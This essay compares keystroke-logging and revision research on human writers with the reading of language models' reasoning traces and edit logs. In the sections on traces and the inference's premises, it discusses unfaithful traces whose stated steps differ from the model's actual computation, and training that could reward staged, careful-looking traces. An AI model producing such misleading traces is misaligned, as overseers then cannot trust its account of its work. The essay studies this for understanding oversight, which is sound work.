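# What Research on Human Writing Shows About Reading an AI Model's Revision History

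## What a drafting history records, and what it is taken to prove

A drafting history is any time-ordered record of how a text was written. If a person wrote the text, the record may be a folder of saved drafts or a log of every key press. If a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) wrote it, the record may be the reasoning the model generated before its answer, or the list of changes it made to a file. Researchers began recording writers systematically in the late 1970s to learn how people compose, but it proved hard to infer the writers' thinking from the records. People who use and supervise AI models now attempt a similar inference when they read a model's drafts, corrections and reversals to find out how it reached its output.

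In *Designing Keystroke Logging Research in Writing Studies*, Leijten and Van Waes (2020) use a real example to show what their recording program, Inputlog, captures. A writer typed "This is", deleted the second word, and typed "was" instead. Inputlog recorded the time of each keystroke to the millisecond. The writer waited 1.2 seconds after typing "is" before pressing backspace, and 0.6 seconds after the second backspace before typing the "w".

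Leijten and Van Waes call the deletion the correction of a typing error, and they may be right. But the same thirteen key presses would also fit a writer who decided to put the account in the past tense, remembered an instruction to do so, or replaced the sentence with another that happened to begin with the same word. A language model can make the same change, either by editing a file or by writing "This is" and correcting it a line later, and a reader would have much the same possible explanations.

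### Records of people writing

Saved drafts are the least detailed record. *Keylogging and screencasting to help investigate L2 writing processes* (Gilquin, 2025) describes them as a few snapshots of composition, which don't show the researcher what happened between drafts. Someone who had only the saved drafts of the sentence above would probably find "This was" in the first draft and never learn that there had been an "is".

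A keystroke log records every key press and cursor movement with its time. Keyloggers began as surveillance tools, and writing researchers started using them around 2000. Gilquin compared 38 students writing in French, their first language, and in English. In both languages, a little over a third of the characters they typed never reached the final text. Leijten and Van Waes plot the logs of two writers who each produced about 2,400 characters from a prescribed set of sources. One took 27 minutes and kept about 85% of what she typed. The other took 43 minutes and kept less than 40%. She spent the first eight minutes almost entirely on reading, drafted for about 15 minutes, then went back to the top and worked through her text in five rounds. These are solid findings about behaviour, and researchers could not have learned them from the finished texts.

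But a log needs interpretation almost from the start. In the "This was" log, nearly two minutes pass before the first letter. The writer may have been planning, or the researcher may have been giving instructions. Leijten and Van Waes leave it to the researcher, who knows what happened in the room, to decide whether those minutes count as writing time.

Screen recordings also show what the writer had on screen. One of the French-speaking learners in Gilquin's collection looked up *salle* in an online dictionary, then looked up one of the translations, "hall", in a thesaurus to find a synonym. Inputlog can record that a writer has left the document and for how long, but the video also shows what the dictionary offered and which options the learner passed over. Analysing the videos is laborious, since somebody usually has to watch each one and code it by hand. The videos also don't record what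 the writer was thinking. Gilquin warns that a revision, meaning any change to text already produced, may fix a typo or replace a plain word with a more formal one, and that researchers have to examine it in context to tell which. Leijten and Van Waes write that keystroke data in general "always requires (elaborated) inferences".

### Planning, translating, reviewing

The vocabulary for those inferences comes largely from Linda Flower, a scholar of rhetoric, and John Hayes, a cognitive psychologist. They asked college students to say their thoughts aloud while writing, and analysed the transcripts, known as think-aloud protocols. Researchers dispute how far such transcripts can be trusted. Flower and Hayes's 1981 model has three main activities. Planning covers setting goals, coming up with ideas and organising them. Translating means turning a plan into written words. Reviewing means reading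 and judging the text, and changing it where it falls short. A fourth component, the monitor, governs when the writer moves between these activities. They all draw on the writer's long-term memory and on the task, which includes the assignment, the intended readers and the text so far.

For anyone interpreting a log, the model's most important claim is that these activities recur rather than happen in stages. A writer halfway through a sentence may reread the previous one, notice that it sets up a point the essay won't include, change the goal of the whole paragraph, and only then finish the sentence. Because any activity can interrupt any other, an interpreter can't assume that early key presses belong to planning or first drafting and late ones to revision. A deletion in the twentieth minute might be part of a spelling check or of a new plan for the essay.

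Flower and Hayes also learned little from the protocols about how writers form sentences, because writers are mostly unaware of their own thinking at that level. Later versions of the model added detail to other parts. The 2014 version, which Leijten and Van Waes use, puts motivation at the top as a form of control, and memory, reading and attention at the bottom as resources.

Keystroke researchers have tried to detect the three activities in the timing of keystrokes. *IRIS* (2026) presents a tool that turns keystroke logs into a version history for writers to explore. It adapts an earlier scheme that uses the Flower and Hayes model to infer a writer's mental state from pauses and typing. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) explicitly attributes long pauses to planning, bursts of typing about a clause long to translating, and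 characteristic patterns of deletion and retyping to revising. It proposes using these patterns to determine whether a person composed a text.

Even if planning always produces long pauses, a long pause need not mean planning, since the writer may have been rereading, searching for a word, or looking out of the window. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) states that log observations "do not identify cognitive activities uniquely". A writer can also review a whole page, approve of it, and leave no mark in the log.

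### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it runs a fixed series of calculations and arrives at a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as

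$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means "with this added at the end".

During this cycle, the model holds information in its context and its activations. The context is the text the model can read at a given step, which consists of its instructions, the user's request, any documents supplied, and everything the model has generated so far. The activations are the numbers the model computes to produce the next token. They last for only one cycle, although in practice the software stores some of them in a key-value cache to save time. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache contains nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens.

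They offer an analogy in which you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You could still solve the problem if you wrote down what you would need next. But you might do several sums in your head for each word you wrote, and you might use abbreviations that only you understood. A visitor who later read every word on the board could still misunderstand how you solved the problem.

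Anyone who has the model, the full text and the settings can recompute every activation. A reader who has only the text can see which token was chosen at each step, but not the close alternatives or the calculation that ranked them.

Unlike a person at a keyboard, a model of this type cannot delete text. It writes only at the leading edge, the point where new text is being added, so it corrects itself by adding a sentence that overrides an earlier one. The earlier sentence stays in the context, and the model computes every later token from text that still includes the mistake. The writer who changed "This is" to "This was" removed the "is" from the page and may or may not have kept it in mind.

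### Four kinds of model revision history

A model's revision history is a record of the changes in its work. The term covers records that differ from one another at least as much as a saved draft differs from a keystroke log.

The correction inside a reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its answer, draws the most attention. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, describes Claude as restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. A reader finds phrases such as "wait" or "let me check that", followed by a different result. The trace looks much like a think-aloud protocol.

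Repeated prompting gives a coarser record. A user asks for a draft, comments on it, and asks for another, and the result resembles a student's saved drafts. The drafts don't show what the model had in its context when it wrote the second one. According to OpenAI's documentation as of November 2026, its GPT-5.6 models by default receive the reasoning behind earlier turns when they write the next, but its older models do not. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to its models, describes an interface that treats each request independently unless the developer passes back an encrypted version of the earlier reasoning. If a user asks a model why it cut the second paragraph of its first draft, the reply may rest on the original reasoning or only on the two drafts that the user can also see, depending on the model and a setting.

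An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, such as a program that edits files. The record of each file edit gives the exact text removed and the text that replaced it. Commits (snapshots of a project, each saved with a short message) are less detailed, since many edits may fall between two of them. Agents often also comment on their work. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model reports "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and then edits the file. Such comments can give a reason for an edit, which few keystroke logs do, but the stated reason may not be the actual one.

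Diffusion text models do not follow the cycle described above. Such a model starts from a full-length sequence of blanks or random tokens and works on many positions at once over several rounds, each of which leaves an intermediate state that looks like a draft. *Breaking Diffusion* (Yu, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes how much revision different designs allow. In standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has revealed it, so the successive states show a text being filled in without revision. Other designs can blank out a visible token again or let any token change repeatedly. Yu and colleagues' system randomly scrambles part of the current draft, generates a complete replacement, and keeps it only if it scores better on the model's own measure of how well the words fit together. A word in such a history may therefore change because it was randomly scrambled, and a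 log of the kept drafts would omit all the rejected replacements.

### Summaries in place of traces

Readers outside the companies that build AI models often don't see a reasoning trace. No setting in Anthropic's programming interface returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest Claude models return nothing readable by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request, although it reports how many tokens the reasoning took, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google also returns only summaries. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does return the chain of thought, in a separate field next to the answer, according to its page on the feature, *Thinking Mode*.

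Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. They may well do so and still leave out changes of mind. A summariser could reasonably drop a false start that the model abandoned after two lines, though someone studying revision would want to see it. A correction that does appear in a summary is one model's account of another model's correction, not a verbatim record.

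### History, cause and justification

Even a complete record of a text's history can be mistaken for a record of its causes or its justification. The history is the order in which the words appeared and changed. The causes are whatever led the writer or the model to produce them. The justification is the set of reasons that support what the text states. In the opening example, the history is thirteen key presses. The writer may have typed "was" out of habit, and the past tense may still be justified because the event is over.

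Levy and colleagues separate these with an arithmetical example. The Catalan numbers, a series that turns up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Suppose a program computes each number from the ones before it and writes them out in a row. The row is an accurate history of the program's output, but it would be odd to call it an explanation of how the program got 42. The program might follow the standard definition, which multiplies earlier terms in pairs and adds the results: 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. Or it might use a shorter formula that gets each term from the previous one alone, which here means multiplying 14 by 3. Both programs would write the same row, even though all five earlier numbers help to cause the answer in the first program and only the 14 does in the second.

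A reasoning trace has the same problem, though it consists of English sentences rather than numbers. Levy and colleagues note that a trace may set out a valid route to the answer without matching the computation the model performed. Researchers call a trace faithful when its steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Levy and colleagues conclude from other researchers' experiments that traces are not faithful explanations. The Catalan example proves that a perfect history can leave the causes undetermined, but it could not establish their conclusion alone, because experiments are needed to show how often this happens with real models.

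### The inference and its five premises

Someone who reads a drafting history as an account of how the writer reasoned needs five things to be true. Applied to "This was", they come out like this:

1. Pauses locate the reasoning. The writer thought about the verb in the 1.2 seconds before the first backspace.
2. Edits disclose its content. Since "was" replaced "is", the thought concerned tense.
3. Little that mattered went unrecorded. The writer did not try out a third wording silently and reject it, or settle the question before touching the keyboard.
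4. The recorded steps helped produce the result. Typing "is" and seeing it on the screen led to "was", and the writer would not have arrived there anyway.
5. The expectation of inspection did not shape the record. The writer did not stage the correction for whoever would read the log.

The premises need some adjustment for a model. A model leaves no typing pauses to measure, so a reader who wants to know where the effort went tends to look at how much of the trace each step takes up. The fourth premise becomes a claim that the answer would have been different without the correction. The fifth has to cover training as well as any single occasion, because a developer who rewards careful-looking traces may train the model to produce them.

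The premises can fail separately. The whiteboard solver depends on every word on the board, which satisfies the fourth premise, but leaves most of the sums off the board, which breaks the third. A student's keystroke log may be complete, and the student may have forgotten about the recording, yet a reader may still be unable to tell why the student changed a verb.

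## What pauses reveal about a writer's thinking

Writers' pauses between key presses are shortest inside words, longer between words, and longer still between sentences and paragraphs. In *Constructing theoretically informed measures of pause duration in experimentally manipulated writing*, Hall, Baaijen and Galbraith (2022) count this among the field's relatively well established findings. In *Typing in tandem*, Roeser, Conijn and colleagues (2025) modelled six sets of keystroke data from children and adults and also found longer pauses before sentences than before words.

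Raw pause counts can hide where a writer is most likely to pause. Galbraith and Vedder (2019) give an example in *Methodological Advances in Investigating L2 Writing Processes*. Forty pauses between the words of a 300-word text amount to a pause at about 13% of the words, while an average of 2.5 pauses between the paragraphs of a five-paragraph text amounts to a pause at half of the paragraphs.

Planning a paragraph presumably takes more thought than choosing a word, so these findings support a modest version of the first premise, that over a whole text, writers pause longer where they have more to decide. Someone reading the "This was" log needs a stronger version to tell whether the writer was thinking about the verb during one particular 1.2-second gap.

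### The two-second threshold

Many keystroke researchers ignore pauses shorter than two seconds, largely out of habit. Torrance and Conijn (2023), in *Methods for studying the writing time-course*, trace the counting of pauses back to early research on speech, and they see no strong theoretical reason for any particular minimum. They write that two seconds probably does separate different kinds of mental activity, but that one could argue the same for any threshold from about 250 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Handwriting researchers have used values from 130 milliseconds to 5 seconds, according to *Handwriting processes when spelling morphologically complex words*, though most choose about two seconds. Chenu, Pellegrino and colleagues (2014), in *Interword and intraword pause threshold in writing*, found no precise reason behind the thresholds of one or two seconds. The researchers who chose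 250 milliseconds did so because it takes about that long to dot an "i" or cross a "t".

A two-second minimum also excludes most of the data. Galbraith and Vedder report that well over 90% of the transitions between words took less than two seconds in Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper's 2012 study of people writing in Dutch. Writers probably choose words and structure phrases mostly during those shorter gaps.

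A pause of the same length can mean different things for different writers. In *Modelling typing disfluencies as finite mixture process*, Roeser, De Maeyer and colleagues (2021) warn that dyslexic writers may seem to pause more often merely because they type more slowly, while a proficient typist's hesitations may all be shorter than two seconds and so go uncounted. Age also matters. Among the French schoolchildren whose handwriting Chenu and colleagues recorded, the quickest move from the end of one line to the start of the next took 0.4 seconds for 14- and 15-year-olds and 0.6 seconds for 10- and 11-year-olds.

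What a pause means also depends on where it occurs. A two-second pause before a new sentence may be ordinary planning, but the same pause in the middle of a word suggests trouble with spelling. *The process-disruption hypothesis*, a study of spelling and typing skill, therefore uses a pause threshold of one second within words and two seconds before them.

Even two researchers with the same threshold can get different counts from one log. Suppose a writer waits 1.2 seconds before pressing the space bar and another 1.2 seconds after it. A researcher who adds the two gaps finds a 2.4-second pause between the words, while one who treats them separately finds none. Hall and colleagues prefer to add them, and complain that researchers often don't explain in published studies which method they used.

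These differences may be one reason researchers disagree about whether frequent pausing is a good sign. *In a split second*, a study of handwriting, cites one team that found more pauses in weaker texts and another that found that undergraduates paused more often than fifth graders.

### Matching pauses to mental processes

Hall and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as one of alignment, or matching a record of keystrokes to mental processes. Chenu and colleagues explain why the two don't match one to one. The same process can leave different traces, since a writer can plan while pausing or while writing. A pause may also have several causes at once, and planning need not be one of them. It may relate to the text just written rather than the text that follows. Video could show that a writer scratched their head during a pause, but the writer may have been thinking about the essay at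 the same time.

Joost Schilperoord, who studied pauses in text production, raised a more serious doubt in 2001. He thought it might prove "impossible to relate pause data to ongoing processes" if writing consists largely of intensive problem-solving and heavy editing, with sentence production only one part of it. The doubt makes sense because the words after a pause give some clue to its purpose when a writer moves steadily forward, but may have little to do with the pause when the writer keeps jumping around to make changes.

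In the half-hour essays that Hall and colleagues recorded, only about 55% of the transitions between sentences were linear, meaning that the writer typed straight on without revising or moving elsewhere in the text. About half of the students also went back over their essays after finishing a first draft.

Hall and colleagues respond by analysing only the linear transitions in the first draft. This makes the pauses easier to interpret because they all come from the same sort of activity. But they answer Schilperoord by narrowing the question. Their analysis would exclude the 1.2-second pause before the backspace in the "This was" log, because a revision interrupts the transition. It would also exclude most of the pauses that interest someone studying a writer's changes of mind.

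Even sorting transitions between sentences into linear and non-linear takes judgement. One of the students made 32 transitions, and the researchers' software classed only two as linear. In the log, the researchers found that the student habitually pressed the space bar at the end of a sentence, deleted the space and then typed the full stop. They decided that this was a typing habit rather than revision. They still left those transitions out, but acknowledged that including them would have turned a very low score for linear writing into a very high one.

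The value of a pause also seems to depend on what the writer did beforehand. Hall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Baaijen and Galbraith, who asked some students to outline an essay and others to sum up their opinion in one sentence. Among students who wrote the one-sentence summary, those who paused longer between words and at grammatical boundaries, and typed in shorter bursts, tended to produce better texts. The researchers found no such relationship among those who outlined. Someone analyzing the logs without knowing about the two kinds of planning would have found no connection between pausing and quality.

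Writers also plan while they type, so Roeser and Torrance, in *Flow in mind, flow in fingers*, reject the assumption that a pause directly measures planning effort. They note that writers start many sentences too quickly to have planned them in the pause beforehand.

Researchers could compare pauses with the grammar of the surrounding text to see whether they fall at the edges of clauses or phrases. In *Linguistic and Behavioral Alignment in Writing*, Vasylets and Marín (2025) searched for studies that related keystroke measures to linguistic units in this way and found nine that met their criteria. The studies showed some meaningful links, but they were too few and too different from one another to support definite conclusions.

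### Replacing the threshold with a mixture model

Researchers who distrust thresholds increasingly use mixture models, which treat a set of gaps as a blend of two or more overlapping groups, each with its own typical length and spread. The software guesses the groups, calculates how likely each gap is to belong to each group, adjusts the groups, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. Researchers then compare models with one, two or three groups, using a score that penalises extra groups so that they don't add one for a trivial improvement.

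Hall and colleagues tried this on logs from 32 university students, who had half an hour to write an argumentative essay about veganism or social media. They removed gaps under 50 milliseconds, which mostly came from accidental key presses, and fitted the models separately for each student. No student's gaps within or between words fitted a single group best. Between words, three groups gave the best fit for 23 of the 32 students, so the researchers used three there for everyone. They used two at the other locations. For the 16 students who had outlined their essays, the average estimates were:

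| Location of gap | Average length in each group | Share of gaps in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Within words | 0.14 s; 0.46 s | 95%; 5% |
| Between words | 0.27 s; 0.40 s; 1.29 s | 43%; 40%; 17% |
| At commas | 0.79 s; 4.61 s | 66%; 34% |
| Between sentences | 1.18 s; 5.53 s | 69%; 31% |

Hall and colleagues suggest that the three groups of pauses between words reflect automatic word retrieval, the planning of units within the sentence, and more reflective thought. They estimate that reflective pauses begin at about 1.4 seconds for the average student, well below the usual threshold, and that this point varies by student.

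The mathematics can show that three groups fit better than two, but not whether those names are right. Hall and colleagues propose a test. If the middle group comes from planning phrases or clauses, removing the gaps at the boundaries of those units should leave only two groups. Until someone does this, the labels are reasonable guesses. Chenu and colleagues also found that the best number of groups varied with the child and the text, and they had to choose it by hand. Hall and colleagues have seen two groups rather than three between words in unpublished data from people writing in a second language. Their figures for sentences are also uncertain, because a half-hour essay contains few sentence boundaries.

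Roeser and colleagues studied copying, which removes the need to decide what to say and so leaves fewer explanations for a hesitation. They used 250 recordings of people aged 18 to 25 doing Dutch copying tasks. In one task, the participants typed a phrase meaning "a chaotic cowboy", and in the other they typed strings of consonants such as "tjxgfl". In both tasks, a model with two groups of gaps between keystrokes, fluent and hesitant, predicted the data better than a model with one group.

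When people copied the phrase, fluent gaps between keystrokes typically lasted about 158 milliseconds. Around a third of the gaps were hesitations, which lasted about 95 milliseconds longer. For the consonants, fluent gaps lasted about 429 milliseconds, and nearly three-quarters of the gaps were hesitations, which lasted about 414 milliseconds longer. A gap of 430 milliseconds would therefore be normal for the consonants but a marked slowdown for the phrase. People who hesitated often in one task did not reliably do so in the other. Even though participants were only copying, the researchers could not say for certain whether a given hesitation came from looking back at the text or hunting for a key.

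### What a mixture model can tell a reader

An invented example shows how much a mixture model can improve on a threshold. Suppose that 90% of a writer's gaps between words are fluent, with a median of 0.4 seconds, and 10% are slow, with a median of 1.5 seconds. Both groups are log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the gaps form a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms is 0.5 for the fluent gaps and 0.8 for the slow ones. The probability that a gap of $t$ seconds is slow is then

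$$P(\text{slow} \mid t) = \frac{0.1\, f_s(t)}{0.1\, f_s(t) + 0.9\, f_f(t)}$$

where $f_s(t)$ and $f_f(t)$ are the heights of the slow and fluent curves at $t$. For a gap of 2 seconds, the two terms in the denominator are about 0.0234 and 0.0020, so the gap is about 92% likely to be slow. For a gap of 1 second they are about 0.044 and 0.134, and the probability falls to about 25%. The chances are even at just under 1.3 seconds.

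Suppose that 100 of 1,000 gaps are slow and the rest are fluent. A two-second threshold catches about 36 of the slow gaps and, on average, fewer than one fluent gap. Lowering it to one second catches about 69 slow gaps but also about 30 fluent ones. Because the two groups overlap, neither a threshold nor the mixture model can separate them cleanly, but the researcher can use the model to estimate how uncertain each case is.

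The probability that a gap is slow also depends on the writer. If the writer's fluent gaps had a median of 0.8 seconds and everything else stayed the same, a 2-second gap would have only about a 26% chance of being slow.

Even if the researcher could be certain that a gap was slow, that would show only that something had interrupted the typing, not what the writer was thinking about. Galbraith and Vedder discuss a learner of English who was trying to write that they had been "an eager learner" since childhood. A keystroke log combined with eye-tracking would show the writer typing "started", pausing, rereading, trying "was", pausing again and settling on "have been". But the writer had been speaking aloud while working, and the transcript showed that the idea of "learnt" was on their mind during the pauses. That word would not appear in the log. Researchers can also ask writers about their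 pauses afterwards, though that method has problems too.

### Token delay in language models

For a language model, the closest equivalent to the gap between key presses is the delay between one token and the next, but this delay is a very poor measure of how difficult the choice was. A typical model runs the same series of calculations for each token, so a routine "the" takes about as long as the digit that determines the answer to a sum. The delay depends mainly on the chips, how many other requests they are handling, the network, and how much text is already in the model's context. Some services use a smaller model to predict several tokens ahead and have the main model check them together, so predictable passages can arrive faster. But a user who sees the text stall usually can't tell whether the passage is less predictable or the server is busy. In an agent's log, a three-minute gap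 between file edits may just be the time a test program took to run.

The total wait is more informative, because it depends on how many tokens the model generates. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, though generation slows somewhat as the context grows. On one engineering task, turning on reasoning raised the token count from several dozen to a few thousand, and some models took more than ten times as long. A long wait before an answer therefore usually means a long reasoning trace, even if the user can't see it.

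### Whether a longer trace means a harder problem

Psychologists have long used response time as a measure of mental effort, and several teams have now compared it with the length of models' reasoning traces. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) looked at content moderation dilemmas. Harder cases took people longer and also drew longer traces from models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar relationship on questions that ask for the most plausible explanation. In that study, the researchers had to adjust for question length because longer questions take people longer to read.

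The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from arithmetic. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS models tended to use more tokens on harder sums than on easier ones. People took longer on sums that required carrying when the sums were written in digits, but the effect was not statistically significant when they were written in words. The larger model's token counts showed the same pattern, and the effect for digits held at low, medium and high effort settings. General wordiness would not explain why the model used more tokens on those sums in particular.

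The match is weaker on other tasks. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 made-up words and found no general correspondence between human response times and the number of tokens reasoning models generated, although the relationship was positive for one model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch to find paths through mazes by imitating written traces of the steps taken by A\*, a standard search algorithm. The number of steps A\* needs gives a precise measure of each maze's difficulty. All 500,000 training mazes came from one generator. On new mazes from that generator, the model solved 80%, and the length of its traces roughly followed the number of steps A\* took. On mazes from a structurally different generator, the relationship disappeared. On empty grids with no obstacles, the model solved only 5 out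 of 100 and sometimes produced 32,000 tokens without reaching an answer.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data rather than on its inherent complexity. But their model was tiny and learned by imitation, while developers also train leading reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. The empty grids are also an odd example of an easy problem. They were easy for A\* but apparently very hard for the model, which had never seen one and failed nearly all of them. Still, the explanation could account for some of the disagreement between the other experiments, because models have seen a great deal of arithmetic and, by design, very few of the made-up words. Nobody has shown that familiarity is the reason, but it would be risky to assume that a relationship found on arithmetic holds for an unusual request.

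A long trace can also be a sign of failure. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided models' answers to mathematics problems into ten groups by trace length. For DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, answers with unusually long traces were more often wrong. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, accuracy in the longest group was still 84.4%, a few points below its best. The groups contained different problems, so the errors in long traces may have come from harder problems rather than from reasoning that went off track. Either way, a long trace was a stronger sign of a wrong answer in some models than in others.

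The user's settings also affect how long a reasoning trace is. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounted for 76.7% of the cost of running GPT-5.5 on a set of difficult science questions at the "high" effort setting, and 85.5% on the same questions at the next setting up. A reader who compares the lengths of two traces therefore needs to know that they came from the same model with the same settings.

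Trace length also doesn't capture everything that changes with difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracked models' activations during problem-solving and measured how direct a path the activations took. After adjusting for trace length, the study still found that difficulty affected reasoning models differently from comparable models without the same training, most clearly on competitive programming problems.

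These experiments mostly compare whole traces, whereas someone reading a model's revision history usually wants to compare parts of one. Suppose a model uses 300 tokens to check a date and ten to choose its main argument. The token count is better evidence than a pause in one respect, because the model runs its calculations for all 300 tokens, while a person may spend a two-second pause looking out of the window. But the model runs the same calculations when it repeats itself, and the ten tokens may have mattered more to the answer.

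## What an edit reveals about the reason for it

An edit gives a reader more evidence than a pause does, because the log records both the words the writer removed and the words that replaced them. The second premise is that those words show what the writer was thinking about. Someone who sees a writer replace "is" with "was" concludes that the writer was thinking about tense. That conclusion rests partly on the log and partly on the reader's own inference, and researchers who classify revisions have had to separate the two.

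### Ways of classifying revisions

In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte classified revisions by their effect on meaning. Meaning changes add or remove information, while surface changes, such as correcting a spelling or rewording an idea, do neither. Researchers can apply this scheme to saved drafts as well as to logs, since it requires only the text before and after a revision. But comparing the two versions doesn't always show whether the writer meant to change the meaning. Faigley and Witte counted a change of tense as a surface change, yet the writer who replaced "This is" with "This was" may have wanted readers to know that something had ended.

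In 2006, Eva Lindgren and Kirk Sullivan classified revisions by where they occur. A writer may revise at the leading edge, where the sentence is unfinished and nothing follows it, or go back and change finished text. Haugaard and Dam-Jensen later built on this taxonomy to analyse how writers change form and content as they write. A reader can infer more from a change to a finished sentence, because the log contains a complete old version to compare with the new one. At the leading edge, the old sentence was never completed, and a fragment such as "This is" could have continued in many ways.

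Even the leading edge can be hard to locate. Torrance and Conijn mention writers who keep a bibliography at the bottom of the document and push it down as they type, and others who write the sections of a long text out of order.

Rianne Conijn and colleagues combined earlier schemes into a list of nine properties of a revision in *A Product- and Process-Oriented Tagset for Revisions in Writing* (2022). Several are physical, such as where and when the revision happened, how long it took, and whether the writer inserted, deleted, replaced or moved text. Two others concern the reason for the revision. The orientation is the aspect of the text the revision was meant to change, such as spelling or content. The trigger is what prompted the writer to make it.

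### What a log records and what a coder infers

*A Process-oriented Dataset of Revisions during Writing* (Conijn, Dux Speltz and colleagues, 2020) applied most of this scheme to revisions by 65 students, who wrote essays or summaries in an editor that recorded their keystrokes and eye movements. Software found 7,120 places where a student deleted something, or moved the cursor and began typing elsewhere. Scripts then extracted 31 features of each, including the number of characters deleted, the distance from the leading edge and the length of the pause before it. Five trained coders watched a replay of the typing and judged another 18 features. Nobody coded the trigger, because neither the keystrokes nor the eye movements showed it.

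The "This was" edit divides up in the same way:

| Property | Value for the "This was" edit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Leading edge | Log |
| Action and size | Substitution, with two characters deleted and three typed | Log |
| Timing | 1.2 seconds before the first backspace | Log |
| Orientation | A typing slip, a correction of tense, or the start of a different sentence | Coder's judgement |
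| Trigger | Unknown | Neither |

Most of the students' revisions were small. The average revision removed three or four characters, and the coders attributed about half of them to a slip of the finger. Misjudging the reason for one of these hardly matters. Still, "slip of the finger" is a claim about cause, even though it looks like a description. A coder can safely make that claim when "teh" becomes "the", but not when "is" becomes "was".

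Torrance and Conijn point out that when a writer starts revising partway through a word, it may be impossible to tell whether they were fixing the spelling or changing the meaning. Suppose a writer types "The aff", deletes the last three letters and types "effect". They may have confused "affect" with "effect", or they may have begun a sentence about the affluent and changed their mind. In Conijn and colleagues' data, about half of an average student's revisions began in an unfinished word, and the coders had to write down which word they thought the student had intended.

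Some tools apply a fixed rule instead of relying on judgement. *IRIS* treats a stretch of the log with more than three deletions as reviewing. The two backspaces in "This was" would not qualify on their own. Changing a 6 to a 9 in a table of results would not qualify either, because it takes one deletion, but retyping a misspelt "accommodation" may take a dozen. The tool also divides reviewing into local and global revision, and counts edits as global if they involve punctuation or are far from the insertion point. A computer can apply these rules while someone is still typing, but the number of deletions is a poor guide to how much thought went into them.

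### The eager learner

Spoken commentary can supply some of what a log lacks. In *Language Reflection Fostered by Individual L2 Writing Tasks*, López-Serrano, Roca de Larios and Manchón (2019) gave 21 Spanish learners of English an hour to write an essay on whether home life matters more than teaching quality to success in education. The students wrote by hand and thought aloud in whichever language they liked.

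One learner changed "started" to "was" and then to "have been", pausing in between, and ended up with "as I have been an eager learner since my early childhood". Galbraith and Vedder describe a keystroke log of this clause, but it is a reconstruction because no actual log exists.

A teacher who saw only this record would probably diagnose a grammar problem. English calls for the present perfect with "since my early childhood", and the student changed the simple past to "have been" in two steps. The diagnosis is sensible and accounts for every change.

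The student was thinking about "learnt" during the pauses, which suggests a different explanation, or at least an additional one. The student mentioned it immediately after deleting "started", and the finished clause contains "learner". So the student may have been looking for a way to describe a lifetime of learning, and may have changed the verb to fit the phrase. The student may also have been thinking about tense. But someone with only the log would have had no reason to think about learning until "learner" appeared, and would then probably have taken it for new text, unrelated to the earlier edits.

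This interpretation assumes that what the student said fairly reflected what the student was thinking, which researchers dispute. López-Serrano and colleagues also had to interpret the commentary. They identified 1,044 episodes in which a student dealt with a language problem, about 50 per student, and sorted them by purpose. In compensatory episodes, the student lacked an English word or couldn't recall it, and had to work around the gap. In upgrading episodes, the student had usable wording and wanted something better. The purpose of some episodes was unclear even with the commentary.

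Two of their examples show why the distinction matters. One student wanted to write about *víctimas* of the education system. She knew the word "casualties" from reports of accidents but doubted it would fit, so she wrote that people had "suffered negative effect from the educational system". A more advanced student began with a plain Spanish clause about using what is good and discarding what is bad. She expanded it piece by piece into "by taking advantage of whatever favourable aspects it may offer to you" and a matching second half. The first student was working around a gap in her vocabulary and the second was polishing her style, but a log of either might show little more than some hesitation and then a long phrase.

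Galbraith and Vedder doubt that anyone could infer this difference directly from a keystroke log. They think that, of the strategies López-Serrano and colleagues identified, only rereading and trying out alternatives would be readily visible there.

### How often labellers agree

When two coders label the same edits separately, their disagreement gives some idea of how much guesswork the labeling involves. In Conijn and colleagues' project, pairs of coders did this for 15 of the 65 documents. The team measured the coders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

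| What the coders judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Whether the event was a revision at all | 0.96 |
| Whether it changed the wording | 0.75 |
| Whether it corrected spelling | 0.74 |
| Whether it was a surface change | 0.64 |
| Whether it changed the meaning | 0.59 |
| Whether it continued the previous revision | 0.27 |
| The specific purpose of a change in meaning | 0.22 |

The coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a revision had happened, fairly well on what kind it was, and hardly at all on why a student had changed the meaning. To judge why, they chose between purposes such as adding supporting information, strengthening a claim, softening it, and improving coherence. Conijn and colleagues suggest that agreement on purpose may be low because there were few changes of meaning, only about 14% of an average student's revisions. They may be right, but these are also the revisions that would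 interest someone who wanted to follow the writer's reasoning.

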